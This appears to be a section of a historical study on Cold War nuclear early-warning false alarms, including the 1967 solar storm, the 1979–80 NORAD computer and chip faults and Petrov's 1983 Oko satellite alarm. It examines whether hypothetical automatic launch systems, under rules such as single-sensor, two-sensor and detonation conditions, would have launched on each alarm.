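A short delay would have been less useful on 23 May 1967, when all three BMEWS sites appeared to be jammed. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, attribute this to an exceptionally strong burst of radio waves from the sun. All three sites were in view of the sun, and the burst interfered with their radar frequency. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war, and SAC prepared more bombers for take-off. Solar forecasters at NORAD then persuaded senior officers that the sun was the likely cause. Al Buckles, the controller on duty at SAC, recalls in National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* that this took about ten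 minutes and that nobody called the President.

It is uncertain how close the United States came to war, although the American Geophysical Union titled its press release *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*. The paper by Delores Knipp and colleagues relies partly on participants' memories, and the earlier military account it quotes does not describe the incident in detail. In CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*, Knipp, the lead author, said she could not tell whether the United States had been on the verge of launching more aircraft. Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* says that some crews apparently went as far as the runway, but no detailed accounts exist for individual bases. The additional bombers did not take off. If they had, the storm's disruption of long-distance radio could have made them hard to recall.

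A machine that counted a jammed radar as a lost one would probably have launched. A single solar burst affected all three sites, so requiring them to fail together would not have prevented the launch. Designers might have thought that requirement safe because unrelated breakdowns would rarely coincide. A five-minute delay, which would have been enough in 1961, would have expired before the forecasters had established the cause.

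It is less certain whether a machine that read radar data would have launched. The accounts of 1967 describe jamming, not false missiles, so a machine designed to launch on a missile report would probably have done nothing. But solar noise can also look like missiles. Knipp and colleagues quote an Air Force record from July 2002 in which a NORAD radar site reported "multiple inbounds" after a solar flare.

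### The bomb-alarm network and the 1965 blackout

A command post that lost contact with a radar site or a city needed to know whether a nuclear explosion was the cause. The Air Force hired the telegraph company Western Union to build a network to detect such explosions, called the Bomb Alarm System. According to a declassified NORAD history, it entered service on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radar sites. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* says it operated from 1961 to 1967, but the NORAD history was written at the time and gives the hour at which the system became operational. The museum says the network was also meant to help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake.

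The sensors were optical devices called bhangmeters, which respond to the flash of a nuclear explosion. computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) notes that the network monitored its own condition continuously. Each location had a light at the command posts that was green when the sensor was working normally, yellow when it had failed or lost contact, and red when it had detected a flash. The flash would arrive before the blast, so the sensor would have time to send its signal before it was destroyed. The yellow light was an important safeguard because it allowed the system to report a broken line without reporting an explosion.

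In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Every bomb alarm in the area should have shown yellow, but Philips reports that two, in different cities, showed red because of errors in their circuits. The display looked as though nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, though the military apparently did not. Philips's short account is the main evidence for this incident, so the details are less certain than those of the 1960 and 1967 incidents.

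If that account is right, the false signals met the first condition of the detonation rule, even for a machine that required two explosions. The machine would still not have launched, because the rule also required loss of contact with the leadership, and Philips does not report that the military command posts lost touch with Washington. But the power failure had exposed the faulty circuits, and a wider failure could also have cut off the leadership. A machine following the loss-of-contact rule might have launched on the yellow lights alone if its designers had counted the bomb alarms as warning sites.

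The Air Force was already planning a system that would have been less prone to false alarms. Its prototype, around Washington, was to combine optical sensors with seismic and electromagnetic ones. A faulty light circuit could not by itself have produced a matching ground shock for the seismic sensors to detect. But according to NORAD's history, the planned expansion to other parts of the United States and Canada had been sent back for further study.

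Better detectors would not have prevented a false alarm caused by a real but accidental nuclear explosion. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed on the ice about seven miles from Thule. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Philips argues that a nuclear explosion was possible with the weapons of that period, and that it would have turned Thule's bomb alarm red and cut the base's other links. This assumes that the alarm was still in service, although the museum says the network closed in 1967. If an automatic system treated an explosion at Thule as an attack on home territory, the accidental explosion of an American bomb there could have met one of its conditions for launch.

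### What a crisis changes

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars towards Cuba, at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly 2012) quotes at length from Sagan's study of this emergency network. Spare parts were short, Laredo's contractor crews were poorly trained, and Thomasville was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency. On 26 October, when only Moorestown was operating as a missile-warning site, its crew detected an unexpected missile. Nobody had arranged to warn them of American test launches, and they took a few minutes to establish that it was a Titan II on a test flight from Florida.

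The more serious alarm came just before 9 a.m. on 28 October. Operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and the facility that normally gave notice of passing satellites had been assigned other work during the crisis. NORAD alerted its command, but there was no explosion at 9:02, and the Moorestown operators then explained the mistake. That afternoon, operators at Laredo, which had just become operational, mistook another satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia.

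A machine reading Moorestown's equipment directly would probably have launched that morning, unless the tape carried a marker identifying it as a test. Requiring a predicted impact before launching would have worked in 1960, but it would have failed here because the false report included a place and time of impact. A machine reading only NORAD's computers might not have launched, since the warning arrived by telephone. The detonation rule would have prevented a launch because nothing exploded, which is also why NORAD dismissed the alarm. A rule requiring at least three missiles would have excluded both of that day's alarms.

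The crisis made warnings less reliable because the Air Force was using equipment and crews it had not had time to prepare. It might also have made a person more inclined to believe a warning, though it would not have had that effect on a machine. The official report on the emergency network recorded no serious false warnings, but Sagan found at least three when he examined log books and unit histories and interviewed participants.

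Leaders might also have switched the machine on only during a crisis. In that case, the moon would not have caused a launch in 1960. But they might well have turned it on during the Berlin crisis in 1961, and would have had even more reason to in October 1962, when radars had only recently begun monitoring Cuba. They could not have relied on a delay to catch mistakes, because Moorestown's crew expected five minutes' warning of a missile from Cuba, or perhaps less. A machine that waited five minutes to check for an error might not have launched before the first warhead arrived.

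## Would an automatic system have launched on the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

A machine that launched on NORAD's processed messages would probably have launched on 9 November 1979, when simulated attack data entered the live warning system. One connected to SAC's display would have launched on 3 and 6 June 1980, when a faulty chip added missiles to messages that should have shown none. A machine reading the satellites or radars directly would not have launched on any of those days, because the sensors detected nothing. It would have been more likely to launch in four lesser-known incidents. A radar reported a missile off Oregon, two sensor sites sent out test data as if it were real, and a Soviet training launch seemed for a few minutes to threaten North America.

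| Incident | Message rule | Single-sensor rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Hebo radar, 3 October 1979 | Launch, unless the machine needed several missiles or an impact on land | Launch on radar data, with the same exceptions; probably no launch on satellite data | Probably no launch |
| Simulated attack, 9 November 1979 | Launch | No launch | No launch if the machine read the sensors directly |
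| Test data, 5 and 6 March 1980 | Probable launch, unless switched off for the tests | Probable launch, unless switched off for the tests | No launch |
| Soviet training launch, 15 March 1980 | Uncertain | Possible launch | Possible launch |
| Chip fault, 28 May 1980 | Launch if the machine acted within six seconds | No launch | No launch |
| Chip fault, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Launch at SAC or the Pentagon; no launch at NORAD | No launch | No launch |

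Neither the loss-of-contact rule nor the detonation rule would have triggered a launch in any of these incidents. Nothing exploded, and no account reports that the command posts lost contact with one another or with the sensors.

### A missile off Oregon

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre called William Odom, by then Brzezinski's military assistant, into a Threat Assessment Conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that an SLBM was in flight and would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski the same day that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

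According to Odom, the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a further call, a NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A machine programmed with the written procedure would have made that call. The officer considered it but decided against it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

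The cause is less certain than later accounts suggest. Hart and Goldwater state that the radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had picked up a rocket body in low orbit that was about to fall back to Earth. The National Security Archive also describes an incoming space object. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that further investigation had made this explanation seem less probable. The radar's software should have been able to tell a falling object from a missile, and investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. He thought the cause might never be known. The senators wrote a year later and may have had the results of a longer inquiry, but they do not say what settled the question.

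How much a second radar would have helped depends on what caused the false alarm. If Mount Hebo's equipment was at fault, another radar would have shown nothing, but if a real object was falling through the atmosphere, another radar might have tracked it too and produced the same false report. Only a different kind of sensor would have provided an independent check, and there is no satellite report of a launch in any of the accounts. A machine that followed the two-sensor rule would probably not have launched. One that relied on Mount Hebo alone would have, unless it also required more than one missile or a predicted impact on land, because the report showed a single missile landing far out at sea.

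Single radars had misled NORAD before. A few weeks earlier, the Perimeter Acquisition Radar had reported with high confidence a track that was actually a falling space object. In June 1978 a computer mistake at the same radar led to a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning, because this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. Other sensors should have detected any missiles first. Designers could have given a machine the same test by requiring reports to arrive in the expected order, but the machine would then have failed to respond if an attacker had disabled the first sensors.

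### Simulated attacks in the live system

On 9 November 1979 the displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

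Brown described the response in a memo to Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The warning system automatically sent the false attack to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors did not support the display. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no SLBMs, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

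Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two intervals may have different start and end points.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President could direct a nuclear war, took off. Neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense was on board. Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Brown assured Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews went to their highest alert, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association,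 also describes a full alert. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the commanders. But he had reason to reassure the President, and SAC had standing instructions at the time to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack.

This was the clearest failure of the message rule. The false data entered at the centre of the network, so NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all saw the same attack, and a machine comparing their displays would have found agreement. A minimum attack size would not have helped either, because the displays showed 1,400 missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation says the test data ran for three minutes, so a machine that waited five minutes and checked again might have found the attack gone. But that wait would have used up all the warning time for the fastest SLBM attack on Washington.

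Under the two-sensor rule, the outcome would have depended on where the system got its data. A system connected directly to the satellites and radars would have received no warning of an attack. One that took both reports from NORAD's computers might have received a simulated satellite warning and a simulated radar track from the same test scenario, and treated them as independent confirmation.

NORAD had already recognised the danger of testing software on the live system and had asked for a separate test computer, but the Pentagon had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that his department had made a recurrence impossible by banning anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned.

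Test data was transmitted as real twice more within four months, this time from the sensor sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March 1980 contractors were testing a Pave Paws radar on the West Coast that had not yet entered service. Its computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of an early-warning satellite, a ground station in Australia had a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as real. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, blamed an operator in the United States for giving the wrong instruction.

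Neither error caused a military reaction. Before the satellite test, NORAD had given the participants 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and opened a telephone line between the command posts. People knew a test was in progress and recognised the mistake at once.

A machine reading either sensor would have needed the same information in a form it could use. Its operators could have switched it off during tests or marked the test data, but on 6 March the switch error sent the data out as real. The radar error would have mattered only if someone had already connected the new radar to the machine. A two-sensor machine would not have launched on either day. However, a radar and a satellite station had both produced false reports within 24 hours, and neither report had a natural cause such as sunlight or weather. The same organisation may test sensors that detect different physical effects,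 and a joint exercise could have produced both errors at once.

### Real missiles from the Kuril Islands

The alarm that Hart and Goldwater date to 15 March 1980 involved real missiles, which sensors can detect, unlike simulated ones. Soviet forces launched SLBMs from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. One launch produced an unusual threat fan, the area where a missile might land, judging by its track so far.

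Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the predicted impact area covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. At 9:32 the conference began and the airborne command post started to roll. By 9:37 NORAD and the Pentagon had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. Odom refers to two missiles and the senators to four. He thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but that convening it was prudent.

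This launch may have satisfied the two-sensor rule, because the missiles were real and both satellites and radars could have detected them. Hart and Goldwater list a U.S. radar in the region, Cobra Dane on Shemya in the Aleutian Islands, among the warning sensors. But neither they nor Odom says which sensors detected the launch, so there is no proof that both types did.

If both did, the result would depend on what counted as a report of an attack. A machine could have launched if it required only a launch seen by satellite and a missile tracked by radar, or if it treated any overlap between the fan and North America as a threat. A machine that required both sensors to show a missile heading for North America probably would not have launched, because a longer radar track would have shown that the missiles were falling short. But it would have had to wait for that track, and the officers needed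 about five minutes on this occasion.

If the system had required at least ten detected missiles before launching, the incident would not have triggered a launch under any of the rules. Such a minimum would also keep a system from responding to a small opening attack by submarines.

### The chip that filled in the zeros

The alarms of May and June 1980 began in the equipment that NORAD used to check its own communications. Hart and Goldwater explain that a device called a multiplexer put the results from NORAD's main computer into messages for the other command posts. A faulty integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros in the routine filler messages with 2s, in different parts of the messages to different command posts.

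Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), says that during the fault on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at Fort Ritchie, the alternate to the Pentagon's command centre, showed 9,000 for about as long. NORAD began a technical investigation. Nobody had time to act on the false warning, but a computer would have, unless its designers had made it wait a few seconds for the message to repeat.

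The alarm on 3 June lasted more than half an hour. Podvig (2023) reconstructed it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* from declassified documents and the Senate report. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time and come mostly from a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon display shows missiles that are not a threat, then clears within seconds |
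| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly from the BMEWS radars |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon display shows 200 SLBMs |
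| 02:39 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

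The documents are not fully consistent. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC telephoned NORAD as soon as the first missiles appeared, but Podvig finds no other account of this call. He also finds it hard to explain why the Pentagon raised the conference to a higher level nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. The senators say the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

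Air Force officers gave the Senate investigators three reasons for disbelieving the displays: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving very different numbers. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning, because the boards showing NORAD's figures also showed the sensor reports, which were blank. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days after the alarm also stresses that the directly connected sensors gave no sign of hostile missiles.

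Whether a machine following the message rule would have launched depended on where it was connected. The data for NORAD's own display did not pass through the faulty device, so a machine at NORAD would have received no indication of an attack. A machine at SAC would have launched at about 02:25, and one at the Pentagon twelve minutes later. Fort Ritchie received no false indications that night, so a machine there would not have launched.

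Making the machine compare reports from different command posts would have helped only if it compared the details. On 6 June 1980, when the fault returned, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. A machine set to launch whenever all three displays showed an attack would have launched. If the numbers also had to match, it would have rejected the warnings, as the officers did. But that requirement would not have prevented a launch in November 1979, when the displays matched.

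On 3 June, a faulty chip produced a false report that 220 missiles had landed. In a badly designed system that accepted such a report in place of a detector's report of an explosion, this could have met half of the detonation rule's condition. The system still would not have launched, because contact with the leadership never failed.

SAC's bomber alert came closest to a practical test of the message rule. The duty officer's instructions left him little choice, and the alert sounded within about two minutes on both days in June. It sounded on 6 June even though everyone had known for three days that the system was producing false messages. NORAD had been running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, and the software it had installed to catch any repetition did not stop the false messages. This time the Pentagon convened only a Missile Display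 Conference, which ended four minutes after the first false display. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines, but the President's airborne command post did not move. SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

The Pacific Command's aircraft also took off automatically under a procedure, because a Threat Assessment Conference had been convened. It took off eleven minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false and stayed in the air for several hours. The President's airborne command post taxied into position that night, but a senior officer told it to hold because the missiles had disappeared from the display.

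### The repairs

Engineers were fairly sure they had found the cause. Hart and Goldwater report that a contractor's analysis, with help from NORAD's engineers, identified the chip. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement. Podvig adds that a chip inserting the digit 2 does not fully explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June.

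NORAD first switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software to avoid the suspect device. It then changed its routine messages so that they reported only the state of the circuits and had no space for the number of missiles. NORAD also added an error-checking code, programs to confirm that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Until then, its staff had been unable to see the false messages they were transmitting. The Air Force also obtained a separate test computer, which it had previously lacked, and began using it in September 1980.

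Other changes were to the procedures officers followed. The command posts kept a secure telephone line open so that officers could overrule a false display at once. According to Budura's talking paper, SAC would no longer alert its forces on a NORAD message alone, but would wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the system or until data arrived directly from the sensors. SAC had in effect abandoned the message rule even for starting engines, a reversible step. The full procedures are still not public. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report from 14 June, describes a conference call to explain them to every command, but the government kept the passage setting them out classified when it released the rest in January 2025.

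These repairs would have better protected an automatic system at SAC against the same fault. They would have done less against false data entering NORAD's main computer, as happened in 1979, because a message sent from it that accurately copied the false data would have passed the new checks. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

### The call to Brzezinski

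The best-known story about these alarms is hard to match to a particular one. According to Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski, convinced that the United States would have to retaliate, asked him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

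The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November. The hour fits June, when the alarm ran from 2:25 to almost 3 a.m. in Washington. The Archive's later collection also quotes Odom as saying that he monitored that night's conference call and found it eerie. The figures of 250 and 2,200 don't exactly match either alarm, but they resemble the jumps on the June displays more than the 1,400 missiles of November. June seems more likely, and Gates may have combined the two incidents when he wrote about them years later.

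One remaining problem with the June date is that the Pentagon did not convene the Threat Assessment Conference until 02:49, after NORAD had already rejected the data. If Odom first heard of the missiles through that conference, then in this story Brzezinski was preparing to wake the President over an alarm that the warning officers no longer believed. Whichever date is correct, the false figures reached more senior officials than the official accounts admitted. Pentagon sources had told the *New York Times* that the November warning was not urgent enough to justify notifying top officials.

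### Was the country close to war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the two June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to unleashing a nuclear war. They found that the human part of the system had correctly evaluated the false information produced by the electronic part. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, likewise told Carter that the right people had recognised the June alarms as false within two or three minutes. Starting bomber engines was a precaution to help the aircraft survive, and an attack would have required many more steps, all under senior control.

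The evidence supports this finding for June. No one convened a Missile Attack Conference, the sensors detected nothing throughout, and the displays contradicted one another. But the senators did not reach the same finding about November 1979, when the false attack was coherent and appeared on every screen. They also relied on the fact that only trained people could direct a response. That is no reason to think a machine connected to the same messages would have held back, and if anything it implies that the machine would have launched.

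The two senators worried instead about what would happen if a real attack followed a burst of false data. They noticed an air of confusion after the officers had rejected the June messages, and wondered whether people still searching for the fault could have dealt with real missiles. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

Some officials were less satisfied in private. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that he was disturbed by complacency about such alerts. In June, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside inquiry, arguing that the military should not review its own failures alone. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that a President could choose when to respond, rather than having to do so in the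 five or ten minutes NORAD could give him. Odom was in effect arguing for ride-out, which would have made all of these false alarms much less dangerous.

Outside critics accept that nobody came close to ordering a launch, but doubt that the same luck would hold under other conditions. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought the alarms could have been far more dangerous during a serious political crisis or Soviet missile tests, when officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

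The coincidence that Sagan describes was plausible. The Soviet training launch in March came only eleven weeks before the chip failed on 3 June. If both had happened on the same night, NORAD's messages would have shown hundreds of missiles while the sensors detected real ones rising from the Kuril Islands. The officers would have lost their strongest reason to disbelieve the messages. They might still have noticed that the sensors showed two or four missiles while the messages showed 200. An automatic system that required both a NORAD message and a sensor report, but did not compare the numbers, would have launched.

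## Would an automatic system have launched on the Soviet false alarms?

The Soviet record of false alarms is much thinner than the American one, which includes declassified logs of the 1980 alarms accurate to the minute. Podvig is nonetheless fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known. The best known occurred on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. An automatic system that launched on satellite data would probably have launched that night, but one that relied only on radar or waited for nuclear explosions would not have. Training and calibration data could also have triggered an automatic launch in 1978 and 1979, as could a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

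| Incident | Message rule | Single-sensor rule | Two-sensor rule | With a minimum of ten missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken alert order, mid-1970s | No launch | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| Training data, 13 January 1978 | Launch | Launch on the radar site's reports | No launch, unless the machine accepted radar alone where satellites had no coverage | Unknown, because no account gives the size of the simulated attack |
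| Calibration data, March 1979 | Probable launch | Probable launch on radar reports | Probably no launch | No launch |
| Satellite alarm, 26 September 1983 | Launch if the machine read the satellite centre's message | Launch on satellite data; no launch on radar data | No launch | No launch |
| Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995 | Probable launch | Probable launch on radar data; no launch on satellite data | No launch | No launch |

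The loss-of-contact rule and the detonation rule would not have triggered a launch in any of these cases. Nothing exploded, and no account mentions a loss of contact with warning sites or command posts.

### The night of 26 September 1983

The satellite system, Oko, had been in development since the early 1970s, and the military formally accepted it in December 1982. It could warn of American missiles well before the radars could, but it was not yet dependable. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, twelve Oko satellites had failed by the time of the alarm. Podvig counts seven in operation that September, while *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives nine.

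Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control centre at Serpukhov-15. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen showed "launch". The computer rated the report's reliability as "highest". In Petrov's account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

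The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. Operators also saw no launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Other accounts describe the missing confirmation differently. The BBC says a group of satellite radar operators had registered no missiles. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) refers to a lack of telescope or radar confirmation, and Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check. If the weather was to blame, the lack of a visible launch was only weak evidence that the alarm was false. In every account, the only evidence of an attack came from the satellite system's computers.

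Under Petrov's instructions, the computer readouts were decisive and the other operators were a support service. He nevertheless called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain he was right and later put the odds at 50-50. He felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

Podvig finds three reasons for this judgement in Petrov's account. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, despite the tension between the two countries. He expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the new system was still unproven. Petrov gave the BBC another reason, that the alert looked too clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer reported it, and he doubted that one could have passed them all in that night's conditions.

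A high-level commission investigated and reportedly told the Minister of Defence that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Forden and colleagues tried to reconstruct the positions of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight before it reached the sensor. Just after the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on one line. Clouds high above Malmstrom, with little air above them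 to absorb the light, could have reflected sunlight into the sensor. As successive clouds did so, the computer would have counted each reflection as another launch.

This explanation is an inference, because it assumes that there were high clouds over Montana that day. A later change to the system supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, so that it could view the missile fields from two very different angles. However, Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the alarm. Satellites elsewhere should not have detected a reflection that depended on a single line of sight. If the readings did match, the software was probably more at fault than the reflection theory implies.

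### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the standard account, Petrov withheld the alert from his superiors. The BBC states that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation and that he decided not to report the launches. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) repeats Petrov's later statement that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

The timing makes this account plausible. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet intelligence had also been searching since 1981 for signs that the United States was preparing a first strike. Leaders who feared such an attack might have been quick to believe a warning of one. Petrov said nobody would have contradicted him if he had confirmed the attack. He also believed his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm if one of them had been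 on duty instead.

Podvig considers Petrov's decision commendable but doubts that it prevented a war. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. In his reconstruction, the alarm went automatically from Serpukhov-15 through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Similar alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers would probably have recognised this one as false even without Petrov's assessment. If they had believed it, the most they were likely to do was have the leadership send the preliminary command, which did not itself launch missiles.

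The alarm was probably transmitted automatically up the chain of command, but no published document proves it. In 2000 Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, called this only "possible". They inferred it from Petrov's later account, which suggested that the General Staff had been calling him for more information. The BBC's version also makes more sense if his superiors had already received the alarm, because Petrov could hardly have concealed the apparent launches from them while telephoning headquarters to report that the system had malfunctioned.

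It is harder to establish whether the higher command posts would have rejected the alarm without Petrov. Podvig finds no evidence that they were ready to treat it as real, but so few documents have survived or become public that the lack of evidence proves little. They also had Petrov's assessment to guide them, and nobody knows what they would have concluded if he had confirmed the attack or stayed silent. They would still have had one more chance to discover the error, when the missiles later failed to appear on Soviet radars.

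Podvig's strongest argument is that Soviet leaders apparently meant to wait for explosions before launching, whereas the standard account assumes that they would have launched on warning. Chatham House gives Petrov much more credit than Podvig does, but it also believes that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack, and it says that Petrov's report may have prevented the preliminary command. According to the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, Russia's mission to the United Nations has stated that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The mission had an interest in reassuring foreign governments, but its statement is consistent with the procedure that Podvig describes.

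On this evidence, Petrov probably helped prevent a higher state of alert during a tense month, but he is much less likely to have prevented a war.

If the alarm reached the General Staff automatically, Petrov mattered less in the real event, but an automatic launch system would have been more dangerous, because a machine there would have received the alarm before he had finished his checks. The Soviet Union's other protections were officers who distrusted the warning system and leaders who meant to wait for explosions before launching. An automatic system would have removed the officers' judgement, and it would have waited for explosions only if its designers had required it to.

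### How each rule would have worked in 1983

Under the single-sensor rule, a machine reading the satellite data would have launched within minutes. Requiring the highest reliability rating would not have stopped it, because the computer gave the alarm that rating. Checking the equipment and software would not have stopped it either, because the crew did this and found no fault. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the system announced a "launch" when its sensor had measured only a flash. The software had interpreted the flash before anyone saw the alarm, and a machine connected to that software would have received the interpretation as fact.

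Designers could have made an automatic system that relied on satellites safer by requiring two satellites at different viewing angles to agree. Both satellites would have measured infrared light, so this would still have been a single-sensor rule, but it would have excluded a reflection visible from only one direction. The Soviet Union apparently did not have the second viewing angle until the following year. If the other satellites' readings matched the alarm, as Chatham House reports, this requirement might not have helped.

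An automatic system that relied only on radar would not have launched, and neither would one that required both radar and satellite reports. The satellites gave a warning, but no missiles ever appeared on radar.

Under the message rule, the result depends on which message the machine read. A machine acting on the "missile attack" warning from the computer at Serpukhov-15 would have launched. A machine that waited for the nationwide signal of the same name, which normally required radar confirmation, would probably have done nothing, though no source establishes whether five missiles were enough to bypass some of the network's checks. A machine that waited for the duty officer's assessment would not have been fully automatic, because Petrov would in effect have made the decision.

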